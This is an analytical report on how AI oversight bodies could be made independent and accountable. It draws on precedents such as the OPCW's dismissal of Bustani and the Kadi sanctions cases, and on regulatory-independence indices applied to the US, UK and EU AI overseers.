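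States can act on an inspection finding without waiting for the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, so the vote probably did not cause it, but Iran accused the IAEA of providing a pretext and suspended cooperation. AI inspectors who reported a hidden data centre could face the same accusation and lose the inspected state's cooperation.

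Scher and colleagues' draft would authorise a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort. The member would have to explain its aims publicly, and the Executive Council would judge afterwards whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the Council acts by consensus, so if the attacker were the United States or China, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

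### The chemical weapons organisation removes its director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. Members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, but in early 2002 the United States set out to remove him. American officials accused him of mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani said the real reason was that he had been trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, whose inspectors might then have undermined the case for war.

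The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, first asked its executive council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani but fell short of the two-thirds needed. It then called a special meeting of all members. On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count, so he lost his job although fewer than half the countries taking part had voted for his dismissal.

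Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its members. In July 2003 the tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that international officials cannot be independent if member states can end their appointments at will, and that Bustani had no fair chance to answer the charges. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages.

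He did not get his post back. By the time the tribunal ruled, another director had been running the OPCW for a year and the invasion of Iraq was over. The tribunal could rule that the members had acted unlawfully, but it could not restore the independence the organisation had lost during that year. A tribunal would protect an AI agency's director better if it had to hear the case before the dismissal took effect.

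American pressure does not always succeed. The Bush administration also opposed a third term for ElBaradei as head of the IAEA, and the Washington Post reported that it had listened to his phone calls looking for material to use against him. The administration found little support among other governments and dropped its opposition in 2005.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the director-general would serve four years, renewable once, and the Council could recall him or her. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States could not have a director removed, as it did with Bustani, unless China agreed. But either country could still refuse a second term or block the budget, so a director who hoped to stay would have reason to avoid upsetting either.

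The two bodies would also handle suspected cheating differently. Any OPCW member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within twelve hours. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the OPCW, but their Council would have to agree unanimously before a surprise inspection could start. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. The draft instead relies on each government to watch the other with its own intelligence services. The OPCW's rule is better in principle, though no member has used it in almost thirty years.

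### Blacklisted without a hearing

In 1999 the Security Council created a committee to freeze the assets of people linked to the Taliban, and soon extended the sanctions to al-Qaida. The committee consists of all fifteen Council members. A government could propose a name, and if no committee member objected, every country had to freeze that person's money. The people on the list did not see the evidence or get a hearing, and at first they could not apply for removal themselves.

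Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. He denied supporting terrorism and sued in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled that it had almost no power to review a decision that came from the Security Council. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that an EU law had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out a UN decision, though it did not claim power over the Security Council itself. The EU had given Kadi neither the reasons for freezing his assets nor a real chance to contest them.

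The court gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations, considered his reply and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the Council representing the EU's member states, and Britain appealed. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that none of the accusations justified the sanctions, because one was too vague and nobody had produced evidence for the others. By then the UN had taken him off its list, eleven years after putting him on it.

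The UN did so after a review by its Ombudsperson. The Security Council created that office in December 2009, partly because the first *Kadi* judgment had put its sanctions at risk in Europe. The Ombudsperson questions the governments involved, meets the person on the list and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. Most completed cases have ended in removal.

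This is accountability in Bovens's sense, and it came about because a court outside the UN refused to cooperate. It is still incomplete, because the Ombudsperson deals only with the al-Qaida and Islamic State list and depends on governments to hand over intelligence. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post, resigned in 2021, complaining that the office lacked institutional independence.

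An AI agency might keep a similar list of companies that no one may supply with chips. A cloud company in Malaysia could end up on it because an intelligence service confused it with a smuggler. If the evidence were secret, the company, like Kadi, would struggle to rebut it. Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list, and few companies could survive that long without new chips.

### Immunity and what it leaves

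The Malaysian company could not simply sue the agency, because international organisations normally have immunity from national courts under their founding treaties or the laws of the countries where they work. Immunity is useful because a government that disliked an inspector's report could otherwise have its own judges fine the inspector or seize the agency's computers.

But immunity also protects organisations that have done serious harm. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. A treaty obliges the UN to provide some way of settling private claims against it, but when lawyers for the victims asked for compensation, the UN replied in 2013 that their claims were "not receivable" because they involved questions of policy. American courts upheld its immunity. Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised in 2016, but no court decided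 what the UN owed the victims.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), a case that Indian villagers brought over a power plant, the US Supreme Court held that many international organisations have only the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, which does not cover some commercial activities. A treaty can grant broader immunity, and states would probably grant it to an AI inspectorate.

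A wrongly listed company could still use the agency's own complaints procedure, if there were one, or ask its government to take up the case, which would help only if the government thought the company was worth a dispute. The most promising option would be to sue the government that enforced the decision, as Kadi did. This could work quite well under Trager and colleagues' plan, because governments would enforce the agency's decisions through national trade laws. It would work less well in China, where judges answer to the Communist Party.

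Courts offer the least help after a military attack. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which President Clinton said was involved in making chemical weapons. The owner said it made only medicines, and many people later doubted the American evidence. He sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not second-guess the decision to strike. If a data centre were bombed by mistake under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, its owner could expect a similar ruling.

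### The fear of a world despot

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", and preferred a league of free states. Critics of AI agencies have a similar fear. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, told the New York Times in 2025 that people usually propose world government as the answer to dangers such as AI, and that it could be worse than the dangers themselves. Thiel has a financial interest in light regulation, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Someone who dislikes the EU's AI Office can move out of the EU, but couldn't move away from an agency that covered every country.

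This argument is weak against a scientific panel and fairly weak against a certifier, since a country that fails certification keeps its AI and loses only some trade. It is much stronger against a body that can forbid research everywhere and attack countries that leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. Their proposal would have American and Chinese officials interview some scientists, and would track where people who once worked on forbidden subjects now work. An authoritarian government could easily use such records for other purposes.

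They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They think narrow mandates, transparency and shared control could limit abuses under the treaty. Whether this is reason to accept a good deal of surveillance depends mostly on how likely somebody is to build such a superintelligence within a few years without a treaty. If that is unlikely, the surveillance would bring very little benefit.

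Another worry is that the great powers would write the rules and exempt themselves. The nuclear powers did this in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose would make it easy to do again. They defend the vetoes as realistic, since no treaty could work without the United States and China. Trager and colleagues likewise accept that powerful states may refuse to join unless they get extra influence. That may be so, but it gives weaker countries no reason to regard such a treaty's decisions as fair, even if they have to accept it.

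In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that global AI governance must meet a democratic minimum to be legitimate, even if it produces good results. Roughly, the people subject to general rules should have an equal say in making them, at least through representatives. A body that only carries out the rules can derive its authority from those who made them. Erman and Furendal conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short.

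By this test, a certifier could be legitimate if elected parliaments adopted its standards and could withdraw from them. The treaty body would fail, because two governments could change the rules for everyone else, and one of them does not hold competitive elections. Reserving some Council seats for other countries would help, though many of their governments are not democratic either. Few international bodies would pass a strict version of the test, so it is more useful for comparing proposals than for rejecting them all.

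Supporters of an agency can point out that people are already subject to the decisions of governments they did not elect. When the US commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, a hospital in Nairobi lost access to Fable 5 just as an American one did, but its managers could not vote against the president or write to a member of Congress who needed their support. The hospital also has no say in which safety tests American or Chinese developers skip to stay ahead of each other. In Pettit's terms this is arbitrary power, and it will remain if governments refuse to create an agency.

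The point is good, but it supports only an agency that can restrain Washington and Beijing. An agency that inspected everyone else would add a third authority to the two the hospital already answers to. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) take encouragement from the world's experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, when its inspectors helped remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. That success depended on the United States and Russia agreeing at the time on what Syria should give up.

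If states do create an agency with power over companies, they could easily avoid some of the older bodies' mistakes. The treaty could waive the agency's immunity from claims by companies it wrongly lists, and set aside money to compensate them. It could also create an independent reviewer who can see the secret evidence and suspend a listing. The reviewer could be in place before the agency lists any company, whereas the UN took ten years to appoint its Ombudsperson.

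## Measuring the independence and accountability of AI overseers

The members of the chemical weapons organisation voted out its head, José Bustani, and Collin Burns lost his post at the American testing centre after four days because the White House wanted him gone. Neither man was well protected, but it is harder to say which institution was less independent, or how either compares with Europe's AI Office. Political scientists have used scores to make such comparisons since the early 1990s, first for central banks and then for other regulators.

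Researchers use scores of regulators' independence to test common claims, such as that independent regulators do better work, or that governments make regulators independent to reassure investors. A company can't move a power station once it's built, so it will hesitate to build one if it expects ministers to cap prices before the next election. An independent regulator makes such a cap less likely. Researchers need a measure of independence to check whether governments follow this reasoning.

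### Gilardi's index

The best-known measure comes from the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. He scored 21 features of a regulator's legal position from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), in five groups:

- Agency head (six items): length of term, who makes the appointment, grounds for dismissal, whether the head may hold other government posts, whether the term is renewable, and whether the law requires the head to be independent.
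- Management board (six items): the same questions about its members.
- Relations with government and parliament (four items): whether the law declares the agency independent, what it must report to each of them, and who other than a court can overturn its decisions.
- Finance and organisation (four items): where the money comes from, who controls the budget, who decides the internal structure, and who hires and fires staff.
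- Powers (one item): whether the agency regulates alone, shares the job or only gives advice.

A head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, for example, one with a five-year term scores 0.6, and one with no fixed term scores 0. The overall score is the average of the five group averages:

*I* = (*H* + *B* + *R* + *F* + *P*) / 5

Here *H* is the average of the six scores for the head, and *B*, *R*, *F* and *P* are the averages for the board, relations, finance and powers.

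*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries, using questionnaires that their officials filled in. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. Telecoms and electricity regulators scored about twice as high as those responsible for food safety, medicines and the environment, which fits the argument about investors. Testing AI models is more like regulating food safety, since it mainly protects the public, so governments may feel little pressure to make AI overseers independent.

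Regulators also tended to be more independent in countries where power changed hands fairly often. Ministers who expected to lose office may have wanted to stop their successors from interfering.

Gilardi's index gives each of its five groups of items a fifth of the total score. The group on powers has only one item, so that item counts six times as much as any single item about the agency's head. Gilardi accepted that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary, and he got similar results with other weights.

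### Letting the data set the weights

The political scientists Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that Gilardi's index confuses an agency's independence with the extent of its powers. An agency with wide powers may still have to obey a minister. They also question why the index gives a higher score to an agency whose head is chosen by parliament than to one whose head is chosen by the government. In many countries the government controls a majority in parliament, so the difference may be small.

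Their alternative, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Examiners can work out from many students' answers which questions are hard and which ones separate strong students from weak ones. Hanretty and Koop treated each regulator as a student and each legal rule as a question:

*x* = *α* + *βθ* + error

Nobody can directly observe the regulator's independence, *θ*. The value of *α* reflects how easily regulators in general score well on the item, and *β* reflects how closely the item tracks independence. A higher *x* means a more protective category, such as a six-year term instead of a five-year one.

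Hanretty and Koop analysed survey answers from 175 regulators around the world and found that four of Gilardi's items either had little to do with independence or were related to it in the opposite direction from the one he assumed: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has exclusive powers, and what it must report to parliament. Gilardi had treated reporting to parliament as a loss of independence, but regulators with more of these duties tended to be more independent on other items. This supports Busuioc's view that an agency can be both independent and accountable.

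In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop published the weights for the items they kept. The rule on whether the head may hold other public posts had a *β* of 1.52, compared with 0.58 for the grounds for dismissal and 0.13 for the source of funding. The weights show which rules tend to appear together in statutes, so the low figure for funding does not mean that money hardly matters. A minister who wants to punish a regulator may still find that cutting its budget works best.

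Governments have a broader set of scores in the OECD's *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*, which covers 149 regulators of energy, communications, rail, air transport and water in 42 countries. It scores independence, accountability and scope of action separately, so independence is not confused with power. According to the OECD's *Governance indicators*, the independence questions cover influence from both industry and politicians, but the survey leaves out the United States. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* reports that average independence in OECD countries rose only from 4.11 to 4.14 between 2018 and 2023, on a scale of 0 to 6.

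No published index of this kind appears to cover AI authorities. Rost's ratings come closest, but they apply to whole arrangements, such as the use of risk scores in sentencing, rather than to the legal position of an overseer's head or budget.

### Three AI overseers scored

Gilardi gave a score of 0 wherever a ministry regulated directly, which was the case for about a fifth of his regulators. The American testing centre and UK AISI belong to government departments, and the AI Office belongs to the European Commission. Applied strictly, the rule would give all three a 0 and leave nothing to compare, so the example below sets it aside and uses only the six items on the agency head. The scores are this report's own illustration, not published ratings.

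They count only rules written for the post. For the AI Office, these would be in the AI Act or in the Commission's January 2024 decision setting up the office. The American and British bodies have no founding statute, so the evidence for where they belong in government comes from NIST's web pages and the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet on the reorganisation of Whitehall.

| Item | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Basis for the scores |
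|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No statute for the US centre or UK AISI; the AI Act and the 2024 decision set no term |
| Who appoints the head | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | NIST's pages and the UK fact sheet place each body under one minister's department; the commissioners appoint the Commission's directors collectively |
| Dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No specific rule in any of these documents |
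| Other government posts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No ban in any of them; the US centre's acting head also runs NIST |
| Renewal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No limit in any of them |
| Independence required of the head | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No such requirement in any of them |
| **Average** | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.10** | |

Gilardi has no category for an official whom a department appoints, so "one or two ministers" is the closest fit for London and Washington.

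The AI Office ranks first only because several commissioners appoint its head together. Hanretty and Koop would drop that item. If its weight is set to zero, all three bodies tie at about 0.07 (0.33 divided by 5). Doubling the weight on dismissal instead gives the AI Office 0.13 and the other two 0.09, which leaves the order unchanged.

How missing rules are scored matters at least as much as the weights. All three bodies get 0.33 for dismissal because none has a rule on it, and Gilardi scored the absence of a rule above an explicit power to dismiss at will. But American courts have long held that whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them unless Congress provides otherwise. A coder who followed that principle would give the American centre 0 for dismissal, which would put it alone in last place.

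General staff law could also change the scores. The EU's Staff Regulations, for example, forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, but allow the Commission to retire a director "in the interests of the service".

The AI Office's lead would probably grow on the full index. It could get full marks for powers, which are worth 0.20 of the total, because it is the only enforcer of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The American and British institutes can only advise, so they would get zero for powers. The powers score does not measure whether a commissioner could put pressure on the office's staff.

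### Independence on paper and in practice

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared the legal independence of 16 finance, telecoms and competition regulators in Western Europe with their independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, which he later wrote with Gilardi, lists the signs he looked for, including how often people moved between the regulator and politics, how partisan appointments were, and how much influence politicians had over the budget.

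Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership in a category, such as 0.7 in "independent in practice". If legal independence were necessary, no regulator would score higher in practice than on paper, and if it were sufficient, none would score lower. But Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

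Across the 16 cases, differences in legal independence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in independence in practice. Older regulators tended to be freer from politicians, so UK AISI, founded in 2023, may be less free from them.

Hanretty and Koop studied a larger group of 87 regulators with 321 heads. Because they could not observe political pressure directly, they measured how often each regulator's head changed and how often a new head arrived within six months of a new government. In Greece, for instance, the whole board of the financial markets regulator was replaced after the 2004 election.

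The study found that regulators with more legal independence had more independence in practice, after adjusting for the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a decision. Without these adjustments, the correlation between legal and actual independence was close to zero. Even with them, the effect was modest. To make its regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the study. A regulator's head may also stay in office for years because she does what ministers want, although the careers of the longest-serving heads showed little sign of this.

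By this measure, the American testing centre looks far less stable than any regulator in the study. The average regulator changed its head about once every five years, and the least stable one about once every sixteen months. Burns and his successor, Chris Fall, lasted about seven weeks on average. Two people are a tiny sample, and Fall seems to have resigned, but the table above gives no sign of anything unusual.

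A strong statute can also make an agency look more independent than it is. A coder using Gilardi's scale would give the Federal Trade Commission 0.67 for dismissal, because its statute does not allow a president to remove a commissioner over policy. President Trump nonetheless dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter over policy.

### Whether independent regulators do better work

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. It measured the quality of their work with star ratings from a trade publication, Global Competition Review. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of receiving at least four stars out of five. Moving its legal independence from average to the top fifth raised that chance to just over 40 per cent, a bigger increase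 than adding 100 staff produced.

The ratings draw on a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. They may give higher ratings to authorities that do what suits their profession. The ratings also did not always match legal independence. Germany's cartel office had one of the lower independence scores, yet it earned five stars, as did the Federal Trade Commission, which had much stronger legal protection.

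LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015), by contrast, reports that countries with more independent competition authorities did not have significantly lower inflation or more foreign investment. But central banks, oil prices and taxes also affect inflation and investment, so a competition authority could do excellent work without changing either. The star ratings are subjective, but they are closer to what the authority does. Anyone measuring the quality of AI overseers would face a similar choice, and would probably have to rate the overseers' tests and reasoning, because AI disasters are too rare to use as a measure.

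Neither study shows that independence alone would improve an AI overseer. Competition authorities can order companies to hand over documents, and many can fine them. If an institute became independent but still needed a developer's permission to see a model, its work might not improve.

### Reports that nobody reads

The study of competition authorities also scored accountability to politicians, using eleven items. Ten covered whether the authority had to send the government or parliament information, plans, budgets or reports, and one covered whether parliament could hold hearings with the authority's head. Authorities with more of these duties got slightly worse ratings, though the effect was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not others. The lower ratings may reflect the time that routine paperwork takes.

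No item measured whether anyone read the reports or acted on them, although Bovens's definition of accountability depends on that. If Congress required the American testing centre to send it an annual report, the centre's score would rise even if no member read it. UK AISI would get credit because MPs can question its director, no matter how slowly it answers them.

*Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies*, by Maman, Jordana and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by scoring transparency, accountability, participation and inclusiveness, both in law and in practice. Its data cover regulators of food safety, finance and data protection, the last of which is probably the closest to AI.

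Another solution is to score the body that holds the overseer to account, instead of the overseer itself. Bovens and Wille (2020), in *Indexing watchdog accountability powers*, score a watchdog, such as an audit office or ombudsman, on three things: its legal power to demand information, question people and impose sanctions; whether it has the staff, money and expertise to use that power; and how often it uses it. They tried the index on the European Court of Auditors, using official documents and a survey of experts.

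On Bovens and Wille's index, Liam Byrne's business committee in the House of Commons would score fairly well on use because of its inquiry into AI. It would score worse on expertise if its staff could not judge a technical evaluation of a frontier model. Bovens and Wille designed the index for bodies whose main job is scrutiny, so it would need some changes for a committee that also has other work.

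### Secret rules and private money

A coder scoring the White House's reviews of new models could not answer the item on who can overturn a decision, because the seven-page framework for the reviews is secret. Recording "no provision" would be wrong if the framework contains a right of appeal. Hanretty and Koop prefer to treat silence in a statute as missing data, which is fairer when legislators didn't address a point. But if coders treated secret rules the same way, an overseer could avoid a bad score by hiding its rules. "Secret" should be a separate answer and should count against the overseer on transparency.

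Private auditors pose a different measurement problem. No minister appoints METR's head or sets its budget, so it would score well on many of Gilardi's items. But the score would not reflect Anthropic's power to end METR's access or to remove certain information from METR's reports.

Gilardi also gives the top score for funding to an agency funded by fees from the industry it regulates, because a minister cannot threaten to cut that money. By this standard, the AI self-regulator that officials have considered would gain points for being paid by OpenAI and Google, even though that funding is one of the main reasons to fear that they would capture it. The index measures independence from politicians, so a reader who takes it as a measure of independence in general could mistake a higher risk of industry capture for a lower one.

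Scores also go out of date. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how European politicians gave regulators powers over markets such as energy and communications, then politicised those regulators. AI overseers can change faster, as the American centre did within a few months in 2026 without a change in the law.

### What an AI version should ask

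Most of Gilardi's items would still be useful for an AI overseer with a statute. A version for AI would need a few more:

1. Can the government abolish the overseer, move it or change its tasks without a vote in the legislature?
2. Can the overseer examine a model without the developer's consent?
3. Who can stop it publishing a finding, and has anyone done so in the past year?
4. Are its criteria and procedures public, secret or unwritten?
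5. Can developers and members of the public get written reasons for a decision and ask somebody outside the overseer to reverse it, and how long does that take?
6. Has a parliament, court or auditor questioned its work in the past year, and did anything change as a result?

These questions separate the three bodies better than the items on the agency head do. The AI Office can examine a model without the developer's consent, while the American and British bodies cannot. The American centre would score worst on publication, since the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing. The AI Office would get a split score on the fifth question, because developers have much better ways to contest its decisions than members of the public do.

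Publishing the answers separately would be better than averaging them. An average would let a long fixed term for the director offset a developer's veto over reports, although the term does nothing to get a suppressed finding published. Coders could answer the first question from statutes, but the third and sixth would require interviews. Few people know these institutions well, and many of those people work for the institutions or the developers, so each score should come with the evidence for it.

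## Courts, legislatures, publicity and rival overseers compared

A parliament, court or auditor that questions an AI overseer also holds power, so somebody could reasonably ask who watches it. Either the chain of overseers never ends, or the last body in it answers to nobody.

*Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (Braithwaite 2006) calls this an infinite regress, because the only cure for a corrupt guardian at the top of a hierarchy is another guardian above. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak 2024) proves that extra layers cannot solve the problem. In a finite organisation, a chain of reviewers starting from any official must eventually reach somebody whom nobody reviews or return to somebody already in the chain. So if everyone has a reviewer, the reviews form a loop somewhere.

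### Checks in a circle

The main reply to the regress is to let oversight run in a loop. Braithwaite would arrange guardians in a circle, so that each can check the others. But Bendor and Swistak point out that a small circle is not enough, since Caesar, Pompey and Crassus could each review the next and everyone else in Rome would still be at their mercy. To rule out both a single unreviewed ruler and a closed group like this one, a chain of reviews must run in both directions between every two members of the society. In a large country, elections provide many of these chains, because voters can dismiss the people at the top. The proof does not establish whether anyone reviews well.

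Colin Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) found two kinds of overlapping accountability in British public services. In telecommunications, the companies, the regulator and ministers each held information or authority that the others needed, so they constantly had to explain themselves to one another. In privately run prisons, several bodies did similar oversight work. Each prison had a government official on site, called a controller, and critics feared that controllers would come to see things as the prison's director did. Scott expected the inspectorate, the ombudsman or the auditors to notice if that happened. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a similar position to the controllers, but there is no public inspectorate to notice if the same thing happens to them.

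A check can work without anyone using it. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) compares citizens who can contest decisions to newspaper editors. Editors occasionally reject an article, but writers also tone down doubtful claims because they expect an objection. Scott saw this at OFTEL, the telecoms regulator, whose staff often asked barristers how to make their policies "judge-proof". An overseer that never loses in court may therefore be well controlled, or it may face no serious challenge.

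The political theorist John McCormick objects that Pettit's checks make a republic rather aristocratic, as Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) reports. The objection has some force in AI oversight, because most of the overseers are judges and specialists, and developers can afford lawyers who know how to use these checks.

*Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) offers an economic model of why powerful people would respect the circle at all. In the model, rulers can credibly promise to obey a law only if they share power. More people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it.

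### When all the checks fail together

Suppose three bodies examine an overseer's decision, and each misses a serious fault one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the official who keeps the records hides the fault from everyone, the combined failure rate rises to almost 11 per cent, and a fourth or fifth body would hardly reduce it. Scott gives the same warning about hidden information, and adds that it is hard to calculate how much overlap is enough.

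Nearly all AI overseers depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, so they share sources of information to an unusual degree. They could also come to share funders. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid for the auditors, the self-regulator and the standards writers, all three would have the same reason to be lenient with those companies.

When rival overseers answer to the same political leader, that dependence may be the hardest to remove. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in the president's favour. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the decision overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. If Congress set up three rival AI regulators, one president could dismiss the heads of all three. The courts and Congress remain outside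 the president's control.

Extra overseers can make things worse. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the danger. A new guard might be working for the thieves, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. AI testers could also skip a test because they assume another institute has run it. Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can require two guards to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. This rule works best if the two guards have different bosses.

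Khaitan (2023), in *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, argues that watchdogs should be independent of those who want to frustrate the norm they protect and accountable to those who want to uphold it. For an institute that is supposed to test AI models honestly, the first group includes developers and any minister whose job is to promote AI. The second might include a parliamentary committee and the hospitals that rely on the test results.

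### What each device can do

Courts have the strongest powers. A judge can suspend an order within days, make officials hand over records and eventually annul the order, though a final ruling usually takes months or years. Judges know the law but rely on others to explain the technology. Officials can avoid court review by making a request instead of an order, or by withdrawing an order before the hearing. A ruling that upholds a regulator's powers can also weaken other checks. After BT failed to overturn new OFTEL powers in court, MPs complained that the regulator had become "prosecutor, judge and jury". Its head replied that the judges had settled the matter.

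A legislature can summon officials, cut a budget or rewrite the law. It can ask a question within a day, but a new statute often takes years. Its members are mostly amateurs, but Bendor and Swistak show that this is unavoidable because nobody can master every specialty in a modern government and somebody has to review the specialists. Officials can evade a committee by answering slowly or by relying on a friendly majority that won't issue a subpoena.

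Publicity can't force anyone to comply, but anyone can use it, and it can have an effect within hours. It works best when outsiders can judge what they read. Rost notes that any competent statistician could assess the formula behind American sentencing scores if the company disclosed it. Disclosure is much less useful when a model behaves differently under test. Officials can also weaken publicity by publishing only flattering results.

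A rival overseer has more expertise than courts, legislatures or the public, and may be able to repeat a test within weeks. It can usually compel very little unless a statute gives it powers of its own, and a developer can refuse it access. If it uses the same benchmark as the first overseer, it will probably make the same mistakes.

| Case | Courts | Legislatures | Publicity | Rival overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
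| June 2026 export order | Too slow: controls ended a week after a customer sued | Too slow: the hearing came in July | Partly worked: the press published the letter after four days | Never available: no other department had to agree |
| Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic | Split: one designation fell, the other stands | No visible effect | Backfired: officials punished the company's criticism | No visible effect |
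| Secret White House reviews | No known ruling yet on the withheld records | Failed: a senator objected, but the rules stayed secret | Failed: officials blacked out nearly all of 132 pages | Worked once: joint findings with UK AISI came out |
| China's filing system | Failed: judges answer to the party | Failed: so do legislators | Weak: the regulator lists approvals, not refusals | Failed: seven agencies serve one party |
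| UK AISI | Weak: no statute to enforce | Weak: MPs waited almost two months for a reply | Works when the institute chooses to publish | Weak: foreign institutes mainly compare methods |
| EU AI Office | Available but untested | Weak: Parliament's strongest power is too drastic | Partial: officials did not name the companies they questioned | Weak: the scientific panel can only warn |
| FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine | Worked: judges required SEC review first | Indirect: Congress's auditors examine the SEC's supervision | Weak: no freedom-of-information duty | Available: the SEC hears appeals afresh |
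| Arthur Andersen and Enron | Too late: the firm had already collapsed | Worked afterwards: Congress created an inspection board | Too late: Enron had already misled investors for years | Failed: a competitor gave a favourable review |
| Basel II | Never available: the committee makes no law | Partly worked: Congress held hearings | Unclear: drafts changed after comments | Partly worked: American agencies disagreed in public |
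| UN listing of Yassin Kadi | Worked after years: EU judges annulled the freeze | Never available | Failed: the evidence stayed secret | Worked late: a reviewer's report led to his removal |
| Dismissal of José Bustani | Too late: damages but no reinstatement | Never available: member governments voted him out | Failed: his public defence did not save him | Never available |

More of these failures were due to timing than to lack of power. Andersen, Kadi and Bustani all won in court, but only Kadi got back what he had lost. Courts also did better when they had a written decision to examine. The table probably makes the checks look worse than they are, because it covers only disputes that became public and omits orders that officials never sent because they expected to lose, though it also omits abuses that nobody discovered.

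### Designs for watching the watchers

An inspector general can demand documents from a department and report to its head and to Congress, but cannot order the department to change anything. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had broken the law when he dismissed several inspectors general without notice. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, is safer from such pressure because the president cannot dismiss its head. An AI inspector could send it copies of the evidence during each investigation, so that dismissing the inspector would not suppress the case.

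When a power has an expiry date, an official who wants to keep it must ask for it again. This helps only if somebody seriously reviews the request. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is more useful on a single emergency order, especially if the official who issued the order cannot renew it.

A duty to give reasons prevents officials from changing their story. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic referred to foreign military users. Two days later, an unnamed senior official attributed the export controls to the company's response to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). American courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped an earlier commerce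 secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because his stated reason seemed contrived. Congress could apply the same rule to orders that restrict an AI model.

Cleared parliamentary committees, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, can read secret material, but the British prime minister can keep passages out of that committee's reports. The committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020, after a general election. A committee that oversees classified tests of AI models should therefore set its own publication dates and give officials a short period to object to particular passages.

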